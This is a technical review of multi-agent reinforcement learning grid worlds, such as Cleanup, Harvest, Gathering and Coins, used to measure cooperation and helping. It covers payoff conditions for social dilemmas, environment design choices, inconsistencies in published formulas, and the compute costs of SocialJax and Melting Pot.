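# Experimental environments for measuring cooperation and helping in multi-agent reinforcement learning

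## What these experiments are and the ideas needed to read them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment, each affecting what the others experience. Researchers use it to study cooperation. They build a small simulated world, reward agents for what they achieve in it, and record whether the agents learn to share, hold back or help each other when doing so means giving up some of their own reward. Most of these worlds are grid worlds, which are flat maps of square cells where agents move and act one time step after another.

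One of the best-known environments, Cleanup, contains five agents, a field of apples and a polluted body of water. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats and nothing for cleaning. Waste builds up in the water, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. Above a certain level none grow at all, and the game starts above that level. Nobody can eat until at least one agent leaves the field to clear waste, and while it works, the others can eat the apples that grow as a result. The experimenter wants to know whether any agent will learn to clean without being instructed to, and how much reward it loses by doing so.

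Researchers still use this world. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) runs its experiments in it, and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of five language-model agents into an enlarged version.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it, without being shown the right move. An agent in the apple field starts by moving more or less at random. When it happens to reach an apple, it receives a reward of 1, and after many repetitions it learns to steer towards apples. The agent has then learned a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing actions based on what it observes. For example, part of its policy might be to step forward when an apple is two cells ahead.

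Training and testing run in episodes, fixed stretches of play after which the world resets. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. In Cleanup, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and loses 1 each time it fines another agent. An agent that eats 40 apples, gives three fines and receives none therefore has a return of 37.

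During learning, later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the default used by Leibo and colleagues, an apple 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an apple now. Where eating is rewarded immediately and cleaning only later, discounting lowers the value of cleaning relative to eating.

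Agents usually see only part of their environment, which is called partial observation. In Cleanup, each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 cells, so an agent deep in the field may not see the water or whoever is cleaning it.

Most agents in this literature are also independent learners: each learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. If two neighbours stop cleaning, an independent learner treats this as a change in the apple supply. It does not reason about why the neighbours changed or what they are learning. Each agent's environment therefore keeps changing as the others learn, and a policy that earned high rewards early in training can earn low ones later.

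The formal model for these experiments is the Markov game. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state, and a reward function for each agent. The next state depends only on the current state and the actions all the agents take in it. In the apple world, the state is the position of every agent, apple and piece of waste. When one agent cleans up waste, it changes the state and therefore every agent's chance of getting an apple.

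### The two-player dilemma

The conflict in the apple field is much older than the grid worlds. Game theorists usually write it as a table in which two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector receives T, the temptation. Leibo and colleagues call such a game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

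- R > P: both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.
- R > S: a cooperator does better with a cooperating partner than with a defecting one.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

The last condition contains the two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed is the motive when T > R, because a player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Fear is the motive when P > S, because a player who expects the partner to defect does better by defecting too. The three classic games, with the payoffs Leibo and colleagues give, combine these motives differently.

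| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The last two columns also show how much an agent gives up or gains by cooperating instead of defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives up 1 whatever the partner does. In Chicken, it gives up 1 against a cooperator but gains 1 against a defector, since two defectors get nothing. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a cooperator is the best move (4 against 3), and the only obstacle is doubt about the partner. Hunting the stag therefore shows that an agent has confidence in its partner, but not that it would give anything up. Readers need to know which of these games the agents were playing to interpret a claim that they "learned to cooperate". For groups larger than two,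 researchers make the same comparison with a Schelling diagram, which plots one agent's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of others who cooperate.

### Why the experiments moved to grid worlds

Leibo and colleagues give five reasons why a payoff table is too simple a model of real dilemmas. Real dilemmas unfold over time. Cleaning a river, for example, takes many steps, and an agent can stop partway through. "Cooperate" and "defect" therefore describe policies rather than single actions, since one step towards the water may only be a detour. Cooperation also comes in degrees, because one agent may clean for fifty steps and another for five hundred. Agents do not choose at quite the same moment, so one that sees its neighbour heading for the water can collect apples instead. Each agent also decides with only partial knowledge of the world and of what the others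 are doing.

Leibo and colleagues concede that a more realistic model is of little use if it leads to the same conclusions as a simpler one, so they ran an experiment with two small games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. When the agents were given larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. A theorist working from payoff tables would not expect this difference, because either game can be reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

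Their explanation is that the harder behavior to learn is defection in Gathering, where an agent must aim at a moving rival, and cooperation in Wolfpack, where agents must hunt together. This is a good argument for using grid worlds, but it also makes their results harder to interpret. An agent that fails to cooperate may have learned to be selfish, or it may never have learned how to cooperate, and its return will look much the same in either case.

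### Three kinds of experiment

Papers on "cooperative" agents cover at least three different set-ups, and the differences lie in who gets paid for what.

In a team experiment, all agents share one reward, such as the total number of apples the group eats. Du and colleagues call this the cooperative setting, but the name can mislead because the agents' interests are identical from the start. Such an experiment tests coordination. The main difficulty is that it is impossible to tell from the shared reward alone which agent's action earned it.

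In a mixed-motive experiment, such as the apple field, each agent receives its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. An agent can therefore lose reward by serving the group. In a team of five different language models, Guo, Fang and colleagues found that one cooperative agent maintained the public good even though this lowered its own return.

In a one-sided helping experiment, one agent needs something that only the other can provide. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) put a "leader" behind a door that stays open only while a second agent stands on a switch. Only the leader can collect the apple on the other side, and they score the helper by the leader's reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a world in which the partner is trapped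 at one end of a row of cells and cannot reach food. Tasks like these make help easy to recognise, but helping need not involve a sacrifice. The leader's apple is the only reward in the door task, so the helper gives up no reward by standing on the switch. In a still smaller task from *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026), an agent holds a single piece of food and can eat it, pass it to a passive partner or stay put. Passing means going without the food, so the paper measures how often the agent helps separately from how much energy it loses.

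### What a common reward hides

Success in a team experiment, where all agents share a common reward, doesn't show that an agent would give up its own reward to help others. Suppose an agent eats two fewer apples because it spends time cleaning, which lets the other four agents eat six more between them. The cleaner loses 2 under individual rewards, but if every agent receives the group total, all five gain 4. The cleaner's reward then no longer reflects any sacrifice, and cleaning is simply its most rewarding option. Hughes and colleagues declined to use group reward even as a baseline because they thought maximising joint utility assumes away individual altruism, which they had set out to study.

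In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in their version of the apple-and-river world, using the same learning algorithm under several reward schemes. The mean return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with a common reward. The common-reward result shows that these agents can find a solution, but only the individual-reward result shows what they do when cleaning means giving up reward of their own.

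A common reward is not always the best way to get the river cleaned. When the same researchers had agents exchange part of their rewards, so that another agent's apple counted half as much as one's own, the mean return rose to 1,780, though returns varied widely between runs. They suggest that an agent that gains more from its own apples than from others' can more easily tell which of its actions led to reward. A fully shared reward can also produce a "lazy agent", which does nothing and collects the same reward as the rest.

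*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence, from outside the grid worlds, on whether agents trained on a shared reward carry a habit of generosity into other situations. The researchers trained a language model to work in teams for one collective reward, then put copies of it into games where contributing is costly or risky. Within the team tasks, the share of runs in which an agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%. In a public-goods game without punishment, contributions were about half of the endowment at step 50 of training, peaked at 81%, fell to 31%, and returned to about half by step 200. When punishment was available, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

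In a group version of the Stag Hunt, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents wrote increasingly about the safety of the guaranteed payoff but did not use more openly self-interested language, so the decline looks like fear rather than greed. The study has no matched model trained without the collective reward, so the decline may have another cause. Still, the result counts against the assumption that good teamwork carries over.

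### Cooperation, helping, prosocial behaviour and altruism

Cooperation is behaviour that leaves the group better off than if each agent pursued its own gain. Helping is an act that raises another agent's return or its ability to reach its goal. The helping cost is how much less reward an agent gets from the world by helping than the best it could have got without helping. This cost can be zero, as it is for the agent on the door switch. Prosocial behaviour is the broadest term and covers helping, sharing and restraint that benefits others, whatever the cause. For example, leaving the last apples on a tree so that more will grow is prosocial, although it is not aimed at anyone in particular.

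Cooperation and helping do not always occur together. In a two-player game that Hughes and colleagues call Dictate apples, one agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends whatever it has not yet eaten to the other agent's room. An agent that presses the button gives up apples to help the other, but the total number of apples stays the same, so by that measure the group is no better off. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, two agents can cooperate perfectly while each does what is best for itself.

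Other fields use these terms more loosely. *Taxonomy of Cooperation and Reciprocity* finds ten types of behaviour called "cooperation", many of them barely related. "Altruism" is the least settled of the terms. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, a study of ants that rescue trapped nestmates, defines it as action that benefits others at a cost or serious risk to the actor. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* reserves the word for a willingness to give up payoffs for another, which is a preference or a pattern of behaviour. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe it as behaviour intended to benefit others, whether or not it has a cost to the actor. An experimenter can count acts and costs but needs further argument to establish a preference or an intention, because an agent that cleans the river may have learned only that cleaning leads to apples.

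The argument is harder still when the designer has built in the concern for others. The apples are environment reward, which comes from the world itself. An intrinsic reward is a term that the designer adds to what the agent learns from, such as a small deduction whenever the agent has lately been earning more than the others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to guilt. In Dictate apples, their ordinary agents behaved as selfish players would and did not press the button. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often, although pressing could only lower the number of apples they ate. These agents sacrificed apples, but they may have given up nothing in the total they had learned to maximise, which includes the deduction. The helping cost therefore has to be counted in environment reward.

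## Building a grid world that sets individual gain against the group

The reward an agent gives up by helping includes only reward from the environment, so the designer of a grid world mostly determines it before any agent starts to learn. It depends on where the apples are, how fast they regrow and what one agent can do to another. A small change to one of these rules can remove the conflict between individual and group, so researchers also test whether the finished world contains a dilemma.

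### Design choices and their effect on the incentive

The map determines who can reach the resource and who can keep others away from it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) placed twelve agents in a field of apples that regrow only near other apples, and compared maps that had the same apples but different walls. Where each region had a single entrance, an agent could guard it, and rewards became unequal. With more entrances, or no walls, the inequality disappeared. Guarding also removes the dilemma for the guard, since the apples it leaves will still be there for it later. The map can also add to the time that cooperating takes. In Cleanup (later software spells it Clean Up), the river lies apart from the apple field, so an agent that cleans also spends time walking there.

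The incentive to remove a rival depends mainly on how scarce the resource is. If apples grow back faster than two agents can eat them, neither agent's presence reduces what the other eats. Suppose instead that one apple appears every ten steps and two equally quick agents each eat one every 20 steps. An agent that removes its rival for 100 steps gains five apples, minus the one it misses if the chase takes 20 steps.

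The regrowth rule determines whether eating apples now can reduce later harvests. In Gathering, each apple returns after a fixed time, so agents can't overharvest. If regrowth instead depends on how many apples remain in a patch, an agent that takes the last one destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. The value of waiting then depends on the speed of regrowth and the discount factor. If an empty site regrows with probability p at each step, its next apple is worth γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)) times as much as an apple eaten now. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.83 for p = 0.05, 0.33 for p = 0.005 and 0.09 for p = 0.001. Slower regrowth therefore makes restraint less attractive even to an agent foraging alone.

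The observation window limits what an agent can respond to. Agents in Gathering see 15 cells ahead and 10 to each side. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than fifty game worlds, most of which give agents a window of 11 by 11 cells, covering nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to either side. An agent that cannot see the river from the apple field cannot make its own cleaning depend on whether others clean, or tell a free rider from a neighbour who is away working.

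Most worlds have similar actions for moving and turning, and add one or two that affect other agents or the resource. These extra actions need to be designed carefully because learners also try them at random. In the 2017 experiments of Leibo and colleagues, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over training. With eight actions available, an agent whose learned policy never fires its beam would still fire it about twelve times in a 1,000-step episode at the end of training.

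Punishment is usually a time-out or a fine. A time-out beam takes its target out of play for a while. Perolat and colleagues prefer it because it affects play and not only the score, since the target loses the chance to eat and the shooter loses time aiming. In their experiment, the agents were clumsy for roughly the first 900 episodes of training, and apples stayed plentiful. The agents then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the field about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level, while the agents shot each other more and more. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were eating at once and the apples could regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted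 the field before the episode ended. The total harvest alone would therefore have made this growing conflict look like growing cooperation.

A fine destroys reward without changing the number of harvesters. In the version that Hughes and colleagues use, an agent that fines another loses 1 and its target loses 50, so each fine wipes out the value of 51 apples. A shot that misses deducts nothing. In Harvest, agents with a built-in dislike of earning less than others kept the apples growing by fining those who overharvested, but the group lost a very large part of its reward to the fines.

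In a larger group, each agent gets a smaller share of the benefit it provides. If everyone eats equally fast, an agent that does all the cleaning gets about a fifth of the apples in a group of five and about a seventh in a group of seven. More agents also put more pressure on a shared resource. Perolat and colleagues designed their main map so that one agent could not remove all the apples alone, but several together easily could. They also trained a single agent on a smaller map, and it learned to harvest sustainably. This is a useful control because it shows that the learning algorithm can find restraint when no competitor is present.

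Episode length determines how long restraint has to pay off. Agapiou and colleagues point out that an agent alone in a patch has no reason to eat the last apple until the episode is nearly over. Restraint near the end benefits nobody, so some overharvesting in the final steps is good play. Their version of the game Coins avoids a fixed last step by running for at least 300 steps and then ending at random.

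### Gathering and Wolfpack

The table gives the rules of four worlds as their first papers describe them. Gathering and Wolfpack are from Leibo and colleagues, and Harvest and Cleanup are from Hughes and colleagues.

| | Gathering | Wolfpack | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2 | 2 wolves, chasing a prey | 5 | 5 |
| Reward | 1 per apple | A lone-capture reward, or a larger team reward for each wolf near the capture | 1 per apple | 1 per apple |
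| Resource rule | An apple returns after a set time | Payment depends on who is within the capture radius | Regrowth probability per step of 0, 0.005, 0.02 or 0.05, with 0, 1, 2 or at least 3 apples nearby | Waste appears with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the river; more waste means fewer apples |
| Means of punishment or attack | Two beam hits remove the target for a set time | None that affects the reward | Fine: −1 to the user, −50 to the target | Fine: −1 to the user, −50 to the target |
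| View | 15 cells ahead, 10 to each side | Same as Gathering | 15 by 15 cells | 15 by 15 cells |

In Gathering, neither agent receives any reward or penalty when a beam hits, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the rival is away. Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple takes to return and how long a hit agent stays out, and trained a pair of agents for 40 million steps under each combination. They measured aggression as the number of beam actions divided by the time during which both agents were in play.

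Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

This is good evidence that scarcity can produce conflict between learners with no built-in hostility. The removal time is harder to interpret. The researchers call it the cost of conflict, but a longer removal also gives a larger advantage to the agent that shoots first. The results therefore don't show that agents fight more when fighting harms them more.

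In Wolfpack, either wolf can capture the prey by touching it, and every wolf inside a diamond-shaped area around the prey then receives a reward. Wolves get a bonus for hunting together because, in the game's story, two wolves can defend a carcass from scavengers better than one. Leibo and colleagues varied the size of the area and the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward, and found that increasing either one raised the average number of wolves per capture.

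The wolves sometimes cooperated by meeting first and hunting together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other before touching it. Waiting is the more convincing sign of cooperation because the wolf delays a reward it could take at once. The average number of wolves per capture is weaker evidence, since a large capture area also rewards two wolves that just happen to be near each other.

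### How settings of the learner changed the results

The same 2017 experiments included three tests that changed the agents but not the rewards. One was the comparison of network sizes described earlier.

| Change to the learner | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (later rewards count for more) | Rises | Rises |
| Larger store of past experience (1,000,000 steps instead of 100,000) | Falls | Falls |
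| Larger neural network | Rises | Falls |

More patient agents defect more in Gathering because shooting a rival means spending time aiming now to collect extra apples later. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to shoot, because one agent could not eat them all anyway. Leibo and colleagues do not explain why patience also raised defection in Wolfpack.

A larger store of experience gives each agent more examples of what the other does. The researchers suggest that in Gathering this helps an agent dodge more than it helps a rival aim. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

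Because network size can have opposite effects in different worlds, researchers who test only one world and one network size could conclude that simple agents are peaceful or that they are selfish, depending on the world they chose. Repeating the experiment with at least two network sizes takes more computing time but guards against this mistake.

### Harvest and its versions

Harvest is based on the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, and later software has changed its parameters again. In all versions, the chance that an apple regrows at an empty site depends on the number of apples within two cells, but the probabilities differ widely.

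| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Agapiou and colleagues; Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

With one apple nearby, an empty site takes on average 100 steps to regrow in the first version, 200 in the second and 1,000 in the third. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a patch that agents have reduced to a single apple is close to lost in the newest version but has a fair chance of recovering in the oldest. Results from "Harvest" in different papers are therefore not directly comparable. The number of agents also differs, with twelve in the first version, five in the second and seven in SocialJax.

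The starting layout adds a second difficulty, because agents need skill as well as restraint to harvest sustainably. Hughes and colleagues arrange the apples in patches, some more precariously connected than others, so a sustainable policy has to take apples from dense areas first and spare those that link patches.

### Cleanup and a formula that runs backwards

In Cleanup, one piece of waste appears every two steps on average. To keep the amount of waste in the river constant, the group must remove it at the same rate, or about 500 pieces over 1,000 steps. Every agent has a cleaning beam for this, in addition to the beam that imposes fines.

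The main text and appendix of Hughes and colleagues' paper give conflicting rules for how waste affects apple growth, so the rule needs checking before anyone rebuilds the world. In the main text, more waste means fewer apples, and none at saturation. The appendix gives the chance of an apple appearing as 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river. Under that formula, apples would be most likely in a fully polluted river, and agents would have no reason to clean. The formula is almost certainly a mistake, because the appendix also states that the river starts out saturated and that some cleaning is necessary before anyone can earn a reward. A rule of 0.125(1 − x), with x = 1 at the point where waste covers 40% of the river, would fit the description.

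Later papers do not resolve the matter, because they contain similar slips. Agapiou and colleagues write that apples grow at a rate "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river, and then describe a world in which pollution stops growth. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues give this formula:

P = α · min(max((d − θ_d) / (θ_r − θ_d), 0), 1)

Here P is the chance of regrowth, d is the polluted share of the river and α is the highest growth rate. They label θ_d the lower bound of the pollution range and θ_r the upper bound, which again makes apples grow faster in dirtier water. Swapping the labels corrects the formula, so that growth is zero when pollution reaches θ_d and rises to α as pollution falls to θ_r. A designer should take the rule from the released code of whichever version they use, then check that no apples appear when the river is saturated and no agent cleans it.

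Agapiou and colleagues replace the fine with a beam that removes its target for 50 steps, and they report that apples grow fastest when two of the seven agents clean at the same time. In SocialJax, which also has seven agents, apples don't grow at all unless at least three agents clean, so the first one or two to try it get nothing. Agents may then fail to clean simply because they never discover that it works.

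Guo and colleagues also write that the river stays uncontaminated for the first 50 steps. This is hard to reconcile with their reported mean return of 0 for agents with individual rewards, because a clean river would let some apples grow. They may mean that no new waste appears during those steps.

### Public goods and commons

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which an agent cooperates by giving up some of its own reward to provide something that everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which an agent cooperates by resisting the temptation to deplete a shared resource for its own gain.

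Cleaning is a distinct action that takes an agent away from the apples, so an experimenter can count it and attribute it to a particular agent. Restraint cannot be counted this way. An agent may leave an apple to save the patch, but it may also have failed to see the apple or never learned to harvest well. Early in training, for example, Perolat and colleagues' agents kept the field healthy for hundreds of episodes only because they were bad at finding apples. A commons experiment therefore needs evidence that the agents could have taken more, such as their harvest when each plays alone.

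The two dilemmas also differ in how easily agents find a solution. Hughes and colleagues found that when they added a guilt-like term to the agents' reward in Cleanup, two of the five agents came to do most of the cleaning. The same term helped only slightly in Harvest, where the apples change so quickly that it gave a noisy signal about whether an agent had taken too many. A method that produces cooperation in one of these worlds may not do so in others, so a study with the resources for two worlds should include one of each kind.

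### Coins, gifts and other small economies

The nine worlds in SocialJax cover a wider range of conflicts. The last two columns show the mean return Guo and colleagues obtained when they used the same algorithm to train agents on individual rewards and on a common reward.

| World | Agents | Source of the conflict | Individual | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | Taking the other agent's coin pays 1 and costs the other 2 | 39 | 164 |
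| Harvest: Open | 7 | Apples regrow only near other apples | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 7 | As above, in two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 7 | As above, with two entrances to each room | 69 | 342 |
| Cleanup | 7 | Apples need a clean river | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | Iron needs one miner, gold needs two to four | 446 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | One kind pays everyone except the eater | 232 | 398 |
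| Gift Refinement | 5 | Tokens multiply when agents give them away | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 5 | Agents gather tokens that count as cooperating or defecting | 144 | 227 |

The gap between the two columns indicates how much agents could improve in each world. In Coop Mining, Mushrooms and the Arena, agents with individual rewards earn more than half of what agents with a common reward earn. In Gift Refinement they earn about a fifth, and in Cleanup they earn nothing.

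In Coins, each coin has the colour of one of the two agents. Picking up any coin earns an agent a reward of 1, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. When both agents pick up every coin, about half of their coins have the wrong colour, so each coin adds nothing on average to their combined return. If both collect only their own colour, every coin adds 1. The game is easy to interpret because the harm is immediate and falls on a single, identifiable partner. Still, Agapiou and colleagues found that none of the algorithms they tested learned to cooperate in it.

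Gift Refinement is closer to helping. An agent can use a token itself for a reward of 1 or give it to another agent, which turns it into three tokens. If the recipient gives those three away, they become nine, but tokens stop multiplying after this second gift. The first giver gives up a reward of 1 and gains only if the recipient gives something back. Agents can hold up to 15 tokens of each refinement level, so an agent with a full inventory may have less reason to keep what it finds. To measure generosity, a designer should therefore record how many tokens the giver held.

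Mushrooms most clearly separates an act's effect on the agent from its effect on others. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, split equally among all agents. A blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater, and an orange one takes 0.2 from every agent. With five agents, eating a blue mushroom gives each of the other four 0.75 and the eater nothing. The eater also cannot move while it digests, for 10 steps after a red mushroom, 15 after a green one and 20 after a blue one. An agent that helps by eating a blue mushroom therefore gives up the red one it could have eaten and stands still for longer. Blue mushrooms regrow only when an agent eats a blue one, but red ones can regrow after an agent eats any kind, so an agent that eats blue mushrooms may be producing red ones for itself.

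Coop Mining resembles the Stag Hunt. An agent can mine iron ore alone for a reward of 1. Gold gives each miner a reward of 8, but only if two to four agents strike it within three steps. Iron appears two and a half times as often as gold.

In the Arena, agents collect cooperative and defecting tokens and then confront each other, and their payoffs depend on the mix each has gathered. Two full cooperators receive 3 each and two full defectors receive 1 each. When a full defector meets a full cooperator, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator loses 1. When an agent whose tokens are three-quarters cooperative meets a full cooperator, it receives 3.5 and the full cooperator receives 2. Agents can therefore cooperate to different degrees, but the payoffs come directly from a two-player table. This makes the Arena better suited to checking a new method against known theory than to studying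 dilemmas that arise from the world itself.

### Team worlds

In some widely used grid worlds, the agents' interests do not conflict. In worlds based on the video game *Overcooked*, agents fetch ingredients, cook them in a pot and serve the dish, and the team shares the reward. Agapiou and colleagues include seven kitchens, five of them from earlier work. In one, the agents keep bumping into each other in a cramped room. In another, a counter separates them so that neither can prepare and serve a dish alone. Because the reward is shared, an agent that passes a tomato across that counter helps its partner without giving up any reward of its own.

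A task that is too difficult can obscure even this kind of cooperation. Most earlier studies add small extra rewards for intermediate steps during training. Agapiou and colleagues left these rewards out to treat all their worlds alike, and their agents scored close to agents that act at random, even though they had identical interests. They scored poorly because they rarely completed a whole recipe by chance and so had little to learn from.

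Level-based foraging is another common choice. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents can collect a piece only if the combined level of those standing next to it is at least the food's level. A high-level agent can collect low-level food alone but needs others for higher-level food. The designer's reward rule determines whether the environment tests teamwork or self-interest. If all agents share the reward, they only need to coordinate, but if only the agents that collect an item split its value, an agent may prefer a low-level item nearby to a high-level one that would help its neighbours.

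Team worlds are useful controls in a study of helping. If agents cannot pass a tomato when both gain from it, their failure to pass one when doing so would lower their own reward is weak evidence of selfishness.

### Software and computing cost

Melting Pot offers the largest selection, with more than 50 substrates (game worlds) and more than 250 scenarios that test agents with unfamiliar partners. Using it at full scale takes a lot of computation. Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, 25 times as many as in the 2017 Gathering experiments, and ran each training set-up three times per substrate. They split the learning across six TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and ran the games on ordinary processors. Guo and colleagues say that getting results in reasonable time requires more than 1,000 processors. They also note that the algorithm code used for the published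 Melting Pot results is not public, so other groups cannot simply rerun them.

SocialJax rebuilds a small part of Melting Pot in JAX, a Google library that runs numerical Python code on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues tested the speed of both on a machine with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor and 14 CPU cores. The table shows how many steps per second the worlds ran while agents acted at random.

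| World | One Melting Pot copy | One SocialJax copy | 4,096 SocialJax copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Harvest (each version) | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
| Cleanup | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |
| Gift Refinement | 4,100 | 1,500 | 1,200,000 |

A single copy of SocialJax is slower than a single copy of Melting Pot. SocialJax's speed advantage comes entirely from running thousands of copies in parallel, so a researcher without a suitable graphics processor gains little. Adding agents seems to reduce speed only slightly. Most worlds ran about as fast with 20 agents as with fewer, but Cleanup ran twice as fast with 20 as with seven, which suggests that the two measurements also differed in some other way.

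Training takes much longer than these speeds imply, because the neural networks also have to learn. A billion steps of Coins would take about five minutes at the highest speed in the table, but Guo and colleagues report up to three hours for the complete training. They extrapolate from shorter runs to estimate that Melting Pot would take about 150 hours on the same machine with RLlib, a common training library, and 1,300 hours with another, Stable-Baselines3.

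The paper reports speedups of at least 50 times overall, 50 to 400 times for Coins, 50 to 140 times for Cleanup and, in one place, 30 to 800 times. Some of the speedup comes from a simpler task. Melting Pot gives agents a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels, whereas SocialJax gives them an 11-by-11 grid of numbers that stand for objects, so they do not have to learn to recognise an apple. The figures are a fair guide to how long a researcher will wait for results, but they do not show that the same experiment runs 50 times faster.

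SocialJax is the better starting point for most studies of cooperation because it needs less compute, which allows more training runs. Returns in these worlds can differ greatly from one run to the next, and three runs are too few to tell a real effect from luck. Melting Pot is better when a study needs its ready-made partners or a world that SocialJax lacks. Guo and colleagues also mention two smaller packages. One is open-source and contains only Harvest and Cleanup. The other is JaxMARL, a fast general library with a few social dilemmas, including Coins.

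In OpenSocialJax, the language models that act as agents probably use most of the compute, so the speed of the grid simulation matters less.

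## Checking that the world contains the intended dilemma

The rules of a grid world do not settle whether it contains a dilemma. That depends on what agents earn in it by cooperating and by defecting, which researchers have to measure. They reduce the world to a simpler game in which each agent makes a single choice between a whole cooperating policy and a whole defecting policy, then test that game against the conditions for a social dilemma. Game theorists call this empirical game-theoretic analysis. It has five steps:

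1. Obtain policies that cooperate and policies that defect.
2. Combine them in every proportion, from a group with no cooperators to a group with no defectors.
3. Run many episodes of each combination, with learning switched off, and record the average return of the cooperators and of the defectors.
4. Plot both averages as a Schelling diagram.
5. Check whether the two curves meet the conditions.

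A group of seven agents has only eight combinations, so these runs are cheap compared with training. The hard part is obtaining the policies.

### The payoff matrix for two agents

Leibo and colleagues describe a two-agent game with four values, R, S, T and P, which they define as the average returns of whole policies. R, for instance, is the average return to each agent when both follow cooperating policies. These four values form the empirical payoff matrix, and the inequalities for a two-player dilemma apply to it unchanged.

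Formally, a sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game, a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting policies, with no policy in both sets. The game qualifies if the measured payoffs satisfy the inequalities from at least one starting state. A claim that Gathering is a dilemma is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which policies count as cooperating.

Cooperation comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose which policies count as cooperative. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues classified policies by how often they fired their beam. Policies below one threshold counted as cooperators, those above a higher threshold as defectors, and those in between as neither. The cooperators came from training runs where apples were plentiful and players hit by the beam were removed briefly, and the defectors from runs where apples were scarce and removals were long. The researchers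 then matched these policies against each other, one episode at a time, until the average payoffs stabilized.

Across the many settings of apple regrowth and removal time tested, most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed was present because an agent that removes its rival has all the apples to itself. Fear was present because two agents that both fire take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires gets no time alone with them. In Wolfpack, different settings produced all three classic games. Some settings produced no dilemma, so a designer who changes a regrowth rate or a bonus has to repeat the test.

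### The definition for larger groups

Five agents with two choices each would need a table of 32 cells. Hughes and colleagues use averages instead. In a group of N agents of which l cooperate, R_c(l) is the average return of the cooperators and R_d(l) that of the defectors. The paper prints these conditions:

- R_c(N) > R_d(0)
- R_c(N) > R_c(0)
- Fear, which means R_d(i) > R_c(i) for small enough i, or greed, which means the same for large enough i, or both.

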